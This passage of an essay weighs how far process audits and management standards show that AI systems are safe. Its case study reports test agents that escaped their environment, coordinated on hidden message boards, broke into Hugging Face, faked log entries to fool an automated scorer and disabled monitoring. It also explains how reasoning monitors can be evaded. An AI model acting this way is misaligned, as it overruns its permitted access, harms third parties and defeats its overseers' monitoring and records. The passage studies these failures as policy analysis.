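With these numbers, failing the audit is stronger evidence than passing it. Of the 85 systems whose companies fail, 45 are safe and 40 are unsafe, so a failure lowers the chance that a system is safe from 90 to 53 per cent. An audit can be a good way to find careless companies even if passing it is weak evidence of safety.

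### When the evidence is not independent

The 99.3 per cent figure assumes that an unsafe system whose company passed the audit is no more likely than other unsafe systems to pass the test. That may be wrong, because a company with an impressive process may also be good at training systems to pass tests. At worst, all ten unsafe systems that can pass the working test belong to companies that passed the audit, and the figure drops to 98.8 per cent.

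In the worst case, all 60 unsafe systems that got through the audit would pass the weakened test, compared with 95 per cent of the safe ones. Passing would then be slight evidence that a system is unsafe, and the chance that it is safe would fall from 93.4 to 93.1 per cent.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studies this sort of dependence in a model with two lines of evidence, tests of a program and a logical proof that it meets its specification. In one plausible example, adding the second line cut the remaining doubt to a third. But the same mistake can affect both lines. If the specification is wrong, the proof shows only that the program meets a wrong specification, and whoever marks the tests may well accept the same wrong answers. Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which an entirely favourable second line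 of evidence left an assessor less confident, though they took no position on how often this happens with real systems.

An audit and a test of an AI system could share a mistake. If a company misunderstands how its new architecture could be dangerous, its risk assessment will omit the danger and its staff will design a test for something else. The auditor will find that the test matches the risk assessment.

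### Where the audit's error rates come from

The example assumed that the audit's figures would stay at 95 and 60 per cent when the architecture changed, which was optimistic. To measure such figures, somebody would have to follow many audited systems for years and find out which were unsafe, so the figures would describe older systems. A careful process made those systems safer partly because its checklists, standard tests and reviewers drew on lessons from earlier failures. After the architecture changes, a well-run company will still use the checklist, but some items may guard against hazards that no longer exist, and nobody will have written items for the new hazards.

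Suppose that the companies behind 90 per cent of unsafe systems now pass the audit, instead of 60 per cent. Passing the audit then raises the probability that a system is safe only from 90 to 90.5 per cent, and passing the weakened test as well raises it to 91.9 per cent. If the companies behind 95 per cent of unsafe systems passed, the audit would provide no information about safety, because companies with safe systems and companies with unsafe ones would pass at the same rate.

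It probably would not rise that far, because what an auditor learns about the company's people and their authority is informative whatever the company builds. But when a new architecture appears, nobody knows how much the figure has changed.

The starting figure of 90 per cent has the same weakness, since it would also come from experience with older systems. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating experience of earlier similar systems, which is sensible as long as the new system is similar to them. With no relevant earlier systems, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives (0 + 1) / (0 + 2), or one half, which is its value before any evidence is counted.

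There are no figures on how often audits pass deceptive models, even for past models. Researchers can compare certified firms with others on injuries or pollution because people can count those. To measure how well audits catch deception, they would need to know which past models were deceptive, but a model that deceived people successfully would be recorded as honest.

### Whether a good process would notice

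Defenders of process rules can reply that a company that keeps using a useless test does not have a good process. ISO/IEC 42001 requires valid measurement and the European code requires companies to reassess their framework, which supports this reply. The National Research Council committee wanted developers to re-examine their evidence after every modification, on the principle that "a modified system is a new system". A company that took these duties seriously would ask whether its old test still worked on the new architecture.

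It might not be able to find out. Some test failures are obvious immediately. If staff put the 500 pathogen questions to a planner that can't read, they get no answers and know that they need another test. Others become obvious soon after release. If the pharmacy supplier's test misses a dangerous drug combination, a pharmacist may report the bad advice within days.

A test can also fail without any visible sign. In the invented example, 89 per cent of the systems that get through the audit also pass the working test, and 94 per cent pass the weakened one. A company that built 20 such systems would expect about 18 to pass the first test and 19 to pass the second. Nobody could tell from one extra pass that the test had weakened, and a manager who noticed it might think that the company's systems had become safer. The coverage measure for aircraft software failed in a similar way when engineers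 applied it to neural networks. A program that searches a model's chain of thought for deceptive plans could fail this way too. If the model did most of its reasoning in vectors and wrote only a few harmless sentences, the program would report nothing suspicious, just as it would for an honest model.

The company could find out quickly by testing systems it knew to be unsafe. Of 20 such systems, about 2 would pass the working test and about 16 would pass the weakened one, an obvious difference. The defenders' reply is therefore plausible when a company can obtain known failures, by building unsafe systems on purpose or by learning promptly of harm in use. It is much less plausible when the dangerous behaviour is rare, delayed or hidden. For example, a test that catches models deliberately trained to deceive could miss a model that learned to deceive by itself, because that model might deceive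 differently.

Staff also need a reason to check whether their tests still work. If they discover that a test has stopped working, the company may have to delay a release while someone develops another. If they don't, the paperwork is already in order. An auditor can make checking harder to avoid by asking when the company last tried its test on a system known to be unsafe, and what happened. The auditor doesn't need to understand the architecture to ask this, but does need to understand it to judge the answer.

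## Whether managed and certified firms have better outcomes

Researchers have compared firms that follow formal rules for managing risk with firms that don't, using counts of toxic waste, food poisoning and injuries at work. The law required some firms to follow such rules, while others chose to, usually to earn a certificate. Firms that chose to may have been safer to begin with, so the two groups provide different kinds of evidence. Nobody has counted the deceptive AI models that get through audits.

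### Factories that had to plan

In the 1990s, 14 US states passed laws that made factories plan how to reduce their toxic chemicals. Each factory had to review its production processes, set its own reduction goals, and choose its own procedures for meeting them.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 factories to compare those legally required to plan with those elsewhere. The factories that had to plan cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change production to create less waste. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, report from the same research that regulated facilities cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable ones.

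The laws reduced releases by 30 per cent, according to the summary of Bennear's study in *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020). But the difference had disappeared once the laws had been in place for six years.

Planning may lead engineers to cheap fixes, such as mending a leaking valve, which eventually run out. Or factories in other states may have found the same fixes a few years later. Either way, the laws did some good, because they reduced the chemicals released into the air and water during those six years. But the result gives no reason to expect that requiring firms to plan will keep producing improvements.

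Factories also report these figures themselves, and they need not report a chemical that they use only in small amounts. If the limit is 10,000 pounds a year, a factory that cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 has reduced it by only 2 per cent, but its reported releases fall to zero. Massachusetts had one of the planning laws, and Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that this effect could explain up to 40 per cent of the fall in reported releases there. Enforcement may also affect how honestly factories report. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them.

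### Safer juice

Food safety studies can measure harm more directly. In January 2001 the US Food and Drug Administration extended Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, the planning system that meat plants already used, to makers of fruit and vegetable juice. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, Minor and Parrett (2017) used national records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008 to estimate that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. They concluded that its benefits compared well with its cost.

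Their method, difference-in-differences, compares two changes. If *J* is the yearly number of illnesses from juice and *C* the number from a comparison group of foods that the rule did not cover, the estimated effect is

(*J*_after − *J*_before) − (*C*_after − *C*_before)

Suppose illnesses from juice fell by 600 a year and illnesses from the comparison foods fell by 100. The method subtracts 100 as the effect of whatever made food safer in general, and counts the other 500 as the effect of the rule. This works only if, without the rule, illnesses from juice would have followed the same trend as illnesses from the comparison foods. Outbreaks are also irregular, so one large outbreak shortly before the rule could make the rule look more effective than it was.

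The juice rule required producers not only to write plans but also to treat juice so that the number of dangerous microbes fell at least 100,000-fold, which a laboratory can check. The study measured the effect of the whole rule, so it doesn't show how much the plans would have achieved without the target. ISO/IEC 42001 requires plans but sets no such target.

Coglianese and Crum, who cite both studies, warn that positive results are "never guaranteed". An important strength of both studies is that the firms did not choose to be subject to the rules, so eagerness to manage risk well can't explain why they were covered. States that pass planning laws may still differ from other states, for example by enforcing their other pollution laws more strictly.

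### Better management, or better managers

ISO 9001 certification for quality management is voluntary, though customers may insist on it. Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch describe two views of certification in a study of certified firms' financial performance. One is that adopting the standard improves a firm's quality or productivity. The other is that the standard is too general to improve anything, but a certificate can still signal good management.

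An invented example shows how strong the signal can be when the standard has no effect at all. Take 1,000 firms, of which 500 are careful and have 2 injuries a year per 100 workers, and 500 are careless and have 6. Suppose that 400 of the careful firms and 100 of the careless ones earn a certificate, and that earning it changes nothing. The average injury rates are

certified: (400 × 2 + 100 × 6) / 500 = 2.8

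uncertified: (100 × 2 + 400 × 6) / 500 = 5.2

Certified firms have 46 per cent fewer injuries, although certification did not prevent any injuries. A customer choosing a supplier can still use the certificate as a fairly good guide to which firms are careful. But a law requiring all 1,000 firms to get certified would leave the average at 4 injuries per 100 workers, and customers could no longer use the certificate to tell which firms are careful.

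Supporters of requiring AI developers to follow a management standard therefore need evidence that such standards change firms. The most convincing study would assign certification at random, as the researchers in Gujarat assigned pollution auditors. The studies of voluntary certificates described below had to use weaker methods.

### What studies of certificates found

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, for a total of nearly 1,000 companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Those that survived grew faster in sales, employment and average pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

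Matching removes differences that researchers can measure, such as size and industry, but not differences in ambition, which databases don't record. A company that doubts it will survive the year is also unlikely to pay for an audit, which may explain part of the difference in survival. The small effect on injuries is less surprising, because ISO 9001 covers product quality, not workplace safety.

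ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, is closer to the risk that researchers measure. *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) examined more than 3,000 US facilities that the Clean Air Act treats as major sources of pollution, and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The title refers to the standard's weak monitoring and punishment, which make the result more impressive. In a related study of about 3,700 facilities, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations.

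Both studies used statistical controls, which can only adjust for differences that someone has measured. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2019), in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, tried to address unmeasured differences with an instrumental variable, a factor that makes a firm more likely to seek certification but is otherwise unrelated to its pollution. For example, some factories might certify more often only because they are near a certifier's office, which makes audits cheaper. If those factories also pollute less, and location affects pollution in no other way, then certification is probably the reason.

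A study of US makers of transportation equipment found that encouraging ISO 14001 certification might be an effective policy for large firms. An earlier version of the study, *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, found that certification reduced on-site toxic releases at the 10 per cent of sites that released the most. It did not reduce off-site releases, so measuring only on-site releases would overstate the improvement.

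Coglianese and Nash describe a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities by Richard Andrews and colleagues. It compared firms that adopted a management system because a customer demanded it with firms that had neither a system nor a customer demanding one. This reduces self-selection, though customers may also favour suppliers that are already well run. Managers at the firms with systems reported more improvement in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks. The survey, which relied entirely on managers' own reports, found no significant difference in other aspects of environmental performance.

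The table compares the main studies by how well they can rule out the possibility that better firms simply sought or received the treatment.

| Study | Comparison | Result | Could better firms explain it? | Another weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennear (31,000 factories) | States with and without planning laws | 30 per cent lower releases, gone after six years | Less likely, because the law chose the firms | Factories reported their own releases |
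| Minor and Parrett (US illness records, 1998 to 2008) | Juice and comparison illnesses, before and after the rule | 462 to 508 fewer illnesses a year | Less likely, because the law chose the firms | The rule also set a technical target |
| Levine and Toffel (nearly 1,000 companies) | Companies with ISO 9001 and matched companies without it | Slightly fewer injuries; same total injury costs | Yes, in part | The standard does not cover safety at work |
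| *Covenants with weak swords* (over 3,000 facilities) | Facilities with and without ISO 14001, with statistical controls | Larger cuts in emissions | Yes, in part | The most polluting facilities only |
| Nemati and colleagues (transportation equipment) | Instrumental variable | Lower on-site releases at the largest polluters | Not if the instrument is valid | One industry |

Researchers can also mistakenly credit a programme with gains that came before it. In 1998, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the metal-finishing industry started a voluntary programme to improve management, and more than 300 firms joined. These firms could show large environmental gains since 1992, but Coglianese and Nash report that Jason Scott Johnston found many of the gains came before the programme started. Researchers evaluating California's SB 53 could easily make the same mistake, because the largest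 AI developers had safety frameworks before the law required them.

The results point to a modest average benefit that varies considerably between firms. Coglianese and Nash reviewed four studies of management-based programmes and found effects ranging "from clearly positive to marginal to nonexistent". *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) noted that, despite many studies, researchers were still debating whether voluntary programmes cut pollution.

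### Certificates that hang on the wall

One reason for the variation is that firms with the same certificate can use the management system very differently. Engineers at one firm might consult the risk register before they change a process, while at another a consultant updates it the week before the audit. Researchers call the second practice decoupling, because the certificate does not reflect the firm's daily work.

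In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Aravind and Christmann found that certified US facilities differed in how thoroughly they put ISO 14001 into practice. Facilities that implemented it thoroughly had better environmental performance than those that did so superficially. A study that treats all certified firms alike averages the two groups, so it may underestimate what a well-used system can do and overestimate what a certificate alone guarantees.

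It is harder to say what makes a firm use its system. At the conference Coglianese and Nash describe, an experienced consultant said that companies get better results when they adopt a system because they want to manage themselves well than when they adopt one under pressure. Another participant suggested that the system might contribute nothing, because whatever leads managers to adopt it would have led them to improve anyway. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares a management system to a novelist's word processor, which is useful but doesn't explain why the novel is good.

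The participants did not settle how much is due to the system and how much to the managers.

The answer matters for policy because a law that makes a company hold risk meetings can't make the managers care about them. Coglianese and Nash add that many participants thought the largest environmental gains required heavy investment or a different business strategy, and doubted that a management system alone would lead a firm to either. An AI developer might face a similar choice if the only safe option were to delay its best model for a year.

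### The PIP breast implants

Decoupling is usually a matter of neglect. At Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, it was fraud.

European law required an outside organization to assess such implants before a company could sell them, and PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. TÜV Rheinland approved the design, which specified a medical-grade silicone gel, and audited PIP's quality system. PIP then filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone, which nobody had approved for use in the body.

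TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008. It announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone and the paperwork for it. In that time, TÜV Rheinland never inspected the company's business records or ordered a test of the implants.

French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they visited the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court convicted the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

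PIP had collapsed, so many women sought compensation from its certifier, TÜV Rheinland. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received her implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She argued that if TÜV Rheinland had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have seen that the company was not using the approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law had required the certifier to do.

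The European court ruled in February 2017, in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply with the law, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also said that the certifier's role was meant to protect patients, and that national law determined when a patient could claim damages from the certifier.

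National courts then reached different results. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In another PIP case in February 2020, it accepted that a certifier could in principle owe patients damages for breaching its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, the highest civil court overturned a ruling that had favoured TÜV Rheinland in 2018, and in May 2021 the Paris court of appeal held that the certifier had been negligent.

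The European Union also changed its rules, responding to the failure of a process audit partly by adding a technical check. Its 2017 regulation on medical devices requires certifiers to audit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products.

An AI developer could commit a similar fraud by showing auditors one model and selling another. An auditor with access to both files could easily detect this by comparing them, much as a chemist can distinguish two kinds of silicone, though ISO/IEC 42006 does not guarantee that access. It would be much harder for auditors to discover that a model deceives its users if the developer sells the same model it showed them and is also unaware of the deception.

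The court's ruling also relies on a certifier being able to recognize evidence that something is wrong. Any accountant would find missing invoices suspicious, but a new AI architecture may produce warning signs that nobody has learned to recognize.

### How far the evidence reaches AI

The factories and juice makers mostly faced well-understood hazards. A juice maker knows that bacteria are dangerous and that heat kills them, so its plan mainly has to ensure that staff heat the juice every time. The closest AI equivalents are frequent failures on tasks with a clear right answer, such as the pharmacy model's bad advice on drug combinations. A supplier that makes good use of its management system would probably have fewer of these failures, because its staff would record complaints, look for causes and check whether fixes had worked.

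Rare and severe harms are harder to compare across firms, even if researchers agree on how to count them. Suppose that a developer without a certified management system has a 5 per cent chance of a severe incident each year, and that certification halves this. If researchers follow five certified and five uncertified developers for five years, they should expect 1.25 incidents in the uncertified group and about 0.6 in the certified one. If the incidents are independent, the certified group will have fewer of them only about half the time. The groups will tie in about 30 per cent of cases, and in the rest the certified group will have more incidents. So a certificate that halved the risk, a larger effect than Bennear found for toxic releases, could easily appear useless or harmful.

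Offshore drilling has the same difficulty. Britain required oil companies to write a safety case for each installation after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster, which killed 167 workers. The United States made safety management systems compulsory after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, and later added reviews by independent auditors. But *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* concludes that it was still too early to measure how well such rules manage the risks of drilling.

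The National Academies' *Summary Assessment*, from a study of safety rules in high-hazard industries, says that the effects of regulation on catastrophic risk can be hard to detect. It finds that claims about the advantages of different kinds of rules are "too often anecdotal", and recommends that regulators and companies collect data on near misses. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so researchers can use them to compare firms sooner. But it warns that near misses may not be closely enough related to major accidents to serve as a legal standard. For AI, counting the agents that tried to leave a test environment might do little to help predict whether a model will wait until after its release to misbehave.

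Counting incidents also favours firms that don't look for them. A study of data breaches at companies certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, would have to allow for breaches that nobody noticed. A certified company with good monitoring would find more of its own breaches and could look less secure than a careless rival. The bias would be worse for deception by AI models, because a developer with no method for detecting it would report no cases.

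*Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* reviews studies of state programmes in which large firms seem to gain more from compulsory planning than small ones. Coglianese and Nash doubt that small and medium-sized firms can match the management systems of multinationals. If a start-up with 12 employees invents the next important architecture, the average results for established manufacturers will probably overstate how much a management rule can help it.

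When technology is new, firms and regulators may also lack the experience to tell whether a method works. This happened in New Zealand after the government replaced detailed building requirements with performance standards, which, like process rules, let firms choose their own methods. Builders experimented with cheaper materials for blocks of flats, but the materials let in water, and several thousand homes and multi-unit buildings were later found to be at risk of collapse.

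## What the record of AI developers shows

There are too few leading AI developers to compare statistically, as researchers have done with factories. But many of them have published how they intend to handle severe risks, and outsiders can grade those documents and compare them with what happened.

### Grades for the frameworks

By late 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve for the research organization SaferAI. They used 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

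The scores were low. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it matched the best promise any of the twelve had made on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 54 per cent, three times the median.

| Subject | Examples | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
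| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks, what the board sees | 20 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards and monitoring | 21 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Risk identification | Known risks, unknown risks, how harm could come about | 16 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and which measurements show it | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |

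The last column is the most relevant to whether process rules carry over. The best promises in the industry, combined, score 75 per cent on governance but only 39 per cent on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from other industries, while risk analysis for advanced AI may need methods that people are still developing. If so, companies find it easiest to write the part of a framework that depends least on technology.

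Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has listed yet, the task that matters most when an architecture is new. For the risk of losing control of a model, they mostly described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Many used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development.

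Some companies had also weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Outsiders can't easily tell this from a sensible revision. If a company deleted a test, the published edit would look the same whether the test couldn't be run on its new model or the model would fail it.

Harsh grades partly reflect the criteria, which adapt practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One of the graders had helped write the proposal on which the criteria are based. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They also graded only documents, and checked whether commitments were present without judging their quality. A company could therefore score well while ignoring its framework, or take great care while promising little. Other graders have looked beyond frameworks, including the Future of Life Institute, whose AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators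 across six areas of company practice.

### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, comes closer to examining developers' conduct. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and specialist organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about leading models. The researchers classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

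Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86 per cent) of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if the company announced a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

That is a strict test, because a company that fixed a fault quietly would count as having done nothing. The 25 findings with a public response, 14 per cent of the total, are therefore a minimum. If companies quietly fixed half of the other 154, the share acted on would be (25 + 77) / 179, or 57 per cent. But a quiet fix gives outsiders no assurance, because they can't tell it from neglect unless they test the model again.

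Governments did little better. The Belfer Center found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy, and only one led to binding action. It recommends formal mechanisms for response, repair and follow-up, like those in food, drugs and transport. A duty to answer every serious finding would apply to any architecture, but it would help only if outsiders could find the faults.

### The attack on Hugging Face

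In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents in isolated test environments and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It told the agents to hack, but only inside the test. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared software service. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

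In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI gives the following sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test and to the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline the same day and closed the routes they knew about.
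- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. By the next day, the agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied some private data.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the attack the next day and announced this on 21 July.

KQED reported that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI made the connection. The attack came more than six weeks after the first observation in May.

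### The procedures OpenAI had

OpenAI already had much of what a process standard requires. Its report names the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, and an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff oversees the framework and advises the company's leaders. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety and security. California's SB 53 had been in force since January.

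OpenAI does not mention a certificate in its description of this system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might not have covered the event, since a company chooses the scope of its management system. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that few employees used and that OpenAI never meant to release.

Several ordinary process duties were relevant to what happened, including escalation and the authority to stop work. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of the agents' messages, although another team had seen some of them in May. On-call staff did not use the authority to stop work in June. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who may pause an activity after a model misbehaves.

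A third is correction, which under ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to look for the cause of a fault and for similar faults elsewhere. In early July, responders repaired the weaknesses that the agents had used, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for new ones. Finally, OpenAI's monitoring of its models' written reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work rather than research runs like these.

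OpenAI concluded that new agent behaviour may "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". Its responders treated the incident as a compromised server, which they knew how to clean, and their procedure did not prompt them to ask what the agents were trying to do. Car engineers had a similar problem with ISO 26262, which defined a hazard in terms of malfunction. OpenAI's problem arose without a change in architecture, since the agents were language models that wrote their reasoning in words.

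### Whether an audit could have found the fault

Suppose an auditor had examined OpenAI's procedures in the spring of 2026. The table lists facts that emerged later and whether the auditor could have discovered them.

| Fact | Could an audit of procedures have found it before July? |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of written reasoning concentrated on coding, not research runs | Yes, by comparing the systems that OpenAI monitored with the systems it ran |
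| Many research runs shared the same credentials | Yes, this is a routine question in a security audit |
| The incident plan needed a protocol for misbehaving models | Yes, by reading the plan and asking who could stop a run |
| A team saw unauthorized messages in late May | Only through interviews in the following weeks |
| The shared service contained flaws that nobody knew about | No, someone had to attack the service to find them |
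| Training had rewarded some agents for getting round restrictions | No, someone had to search the training records |

An audit could thus have found the weaknesses that made the attack hard to notice and stop, but not why the agents would attempt one. The important gaps are also easy to pick out now, but in the spring they would have been a few items on a long list, and a reasonable auditor might have ranked them below problems with products that millions of people used.

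An auditor who examined only ChatGPT would have missed everything in the table, because OpenAI's products ran with safeguards that the research runs lacked. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during such evaluations, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This supports the case Brundage and colleagues made in January for auditing the whole company, including its research models.

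### What only technical investigation revealed

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought.

The transcripts changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had said its investigation pointed to an attempt to obtain a test's answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). METR found that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They had already worked out how to produce the code that would count as success, but their reasoning shows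 they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack gained them nothing.

The impossible tasks mattered a great deal. Before the attack, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. Per task, an unsolved one was therefore

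(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely as any other to come up there. OpenAI also searched its training records and found that some of the same habits, such as probing the limits of their environment, had become more common during training because they had earned rewards.

At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's transcripts showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries. The fakes that METR found were small experiments, and the agents said they aimed to fool the automated scorer, not people. This should still worry auditors who rely on logs.

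None of this was in a policy, a risk register or a signed approval. Investigators learned much of it by reading what the agents had written to themselves. If the agents had reasoned in vectors instead of text, investigators could still have counted them, followed their actions and read their messages to one another, but would have had to guess at much of the rest.

The investigation had serious limits, even with readable reasoning. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI agreed to a scope that left out its safeguards, its response and the earlier events in training, and OpenAI could redact confidential material. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to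 read most of the transcripts, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants later investigators to have more access, so that they can run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The public account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May, June and July therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

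### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The central allegation is that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards while making deceptive promises about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state also calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI disputes the allegations.

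OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to its published reports, stronger safeguards and cooperation with the attorney general. The first point has some support, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. But a common failure can still be foreseeable, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

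The complaint also alleges, according to Xinhua, that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 to the public. If true, this shows how much a public record can depend on what the company chooses to include, but not how serious the other incidents were or whether OpenAI had a duty to publish them. A few days before the lawsuit, Ziosi and colleagues urged California to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents to the government.

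According to Xinhua, the lawsuit relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not on SB 53. The state is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, but it could count them differently. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and to change them.

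Proving that OpenAI broke its own framework would be harder, since the safeguards that such documents promise generally depend on a model's capability level. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that safety experts took the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity. But OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses what the company's models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, so an outsider who alleges a breach must first dispute the company's assessment. Stelling and colleagues had already pointed out that it was legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53.

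### How to weigh the incident

OpenAI had a safety framework, an incident plan, an advisory group and a board committee, and its agents still broke into another company. Such procedures are therefore not sufficient to prevent these incidents, but they may still help. Nobody knows what the same models would have done at a company without them, and the other developers known to have had similar incidents don't provide a comparison, because they had published safety frameworks too.

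Some of OpenAI's procedures also worked. Its staff shut down the compromised service on the day they discovered the problem, and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. They informed Hugging Face on the day they connected their agents to the attack, and the public a day later. OpenAI then brought in outside investigators and published a long account of its mistakes. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems.

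These may be effects of good procedures, but OpenAI had other reasons to act, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and had evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so silence would have been risky. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and state attorneys general were asking questions.

The best evidence for a process rule is OpenAI's estimate that its present monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. If so, the company could have applied a useful technical check to these runs but did not. A rule that required developers to monitor research models as well as products might have prevented the attack. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI made it after learning exactly what the agents had done. Boone also reports, citing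 the complaint, that OpenAI disclosed in October that some of its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

OpenAI now aims to monitor the reasoning of every model that is connected to tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule, like the stricter isolation of test environments, could apply just as well to a planner or to a model that reasons in vectors. But the 30 minutes start only when a monitor raises an alert, and OpenAI's new monitors look for warning signs mainly in what a model writes.

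## Technical checks that process rules can require

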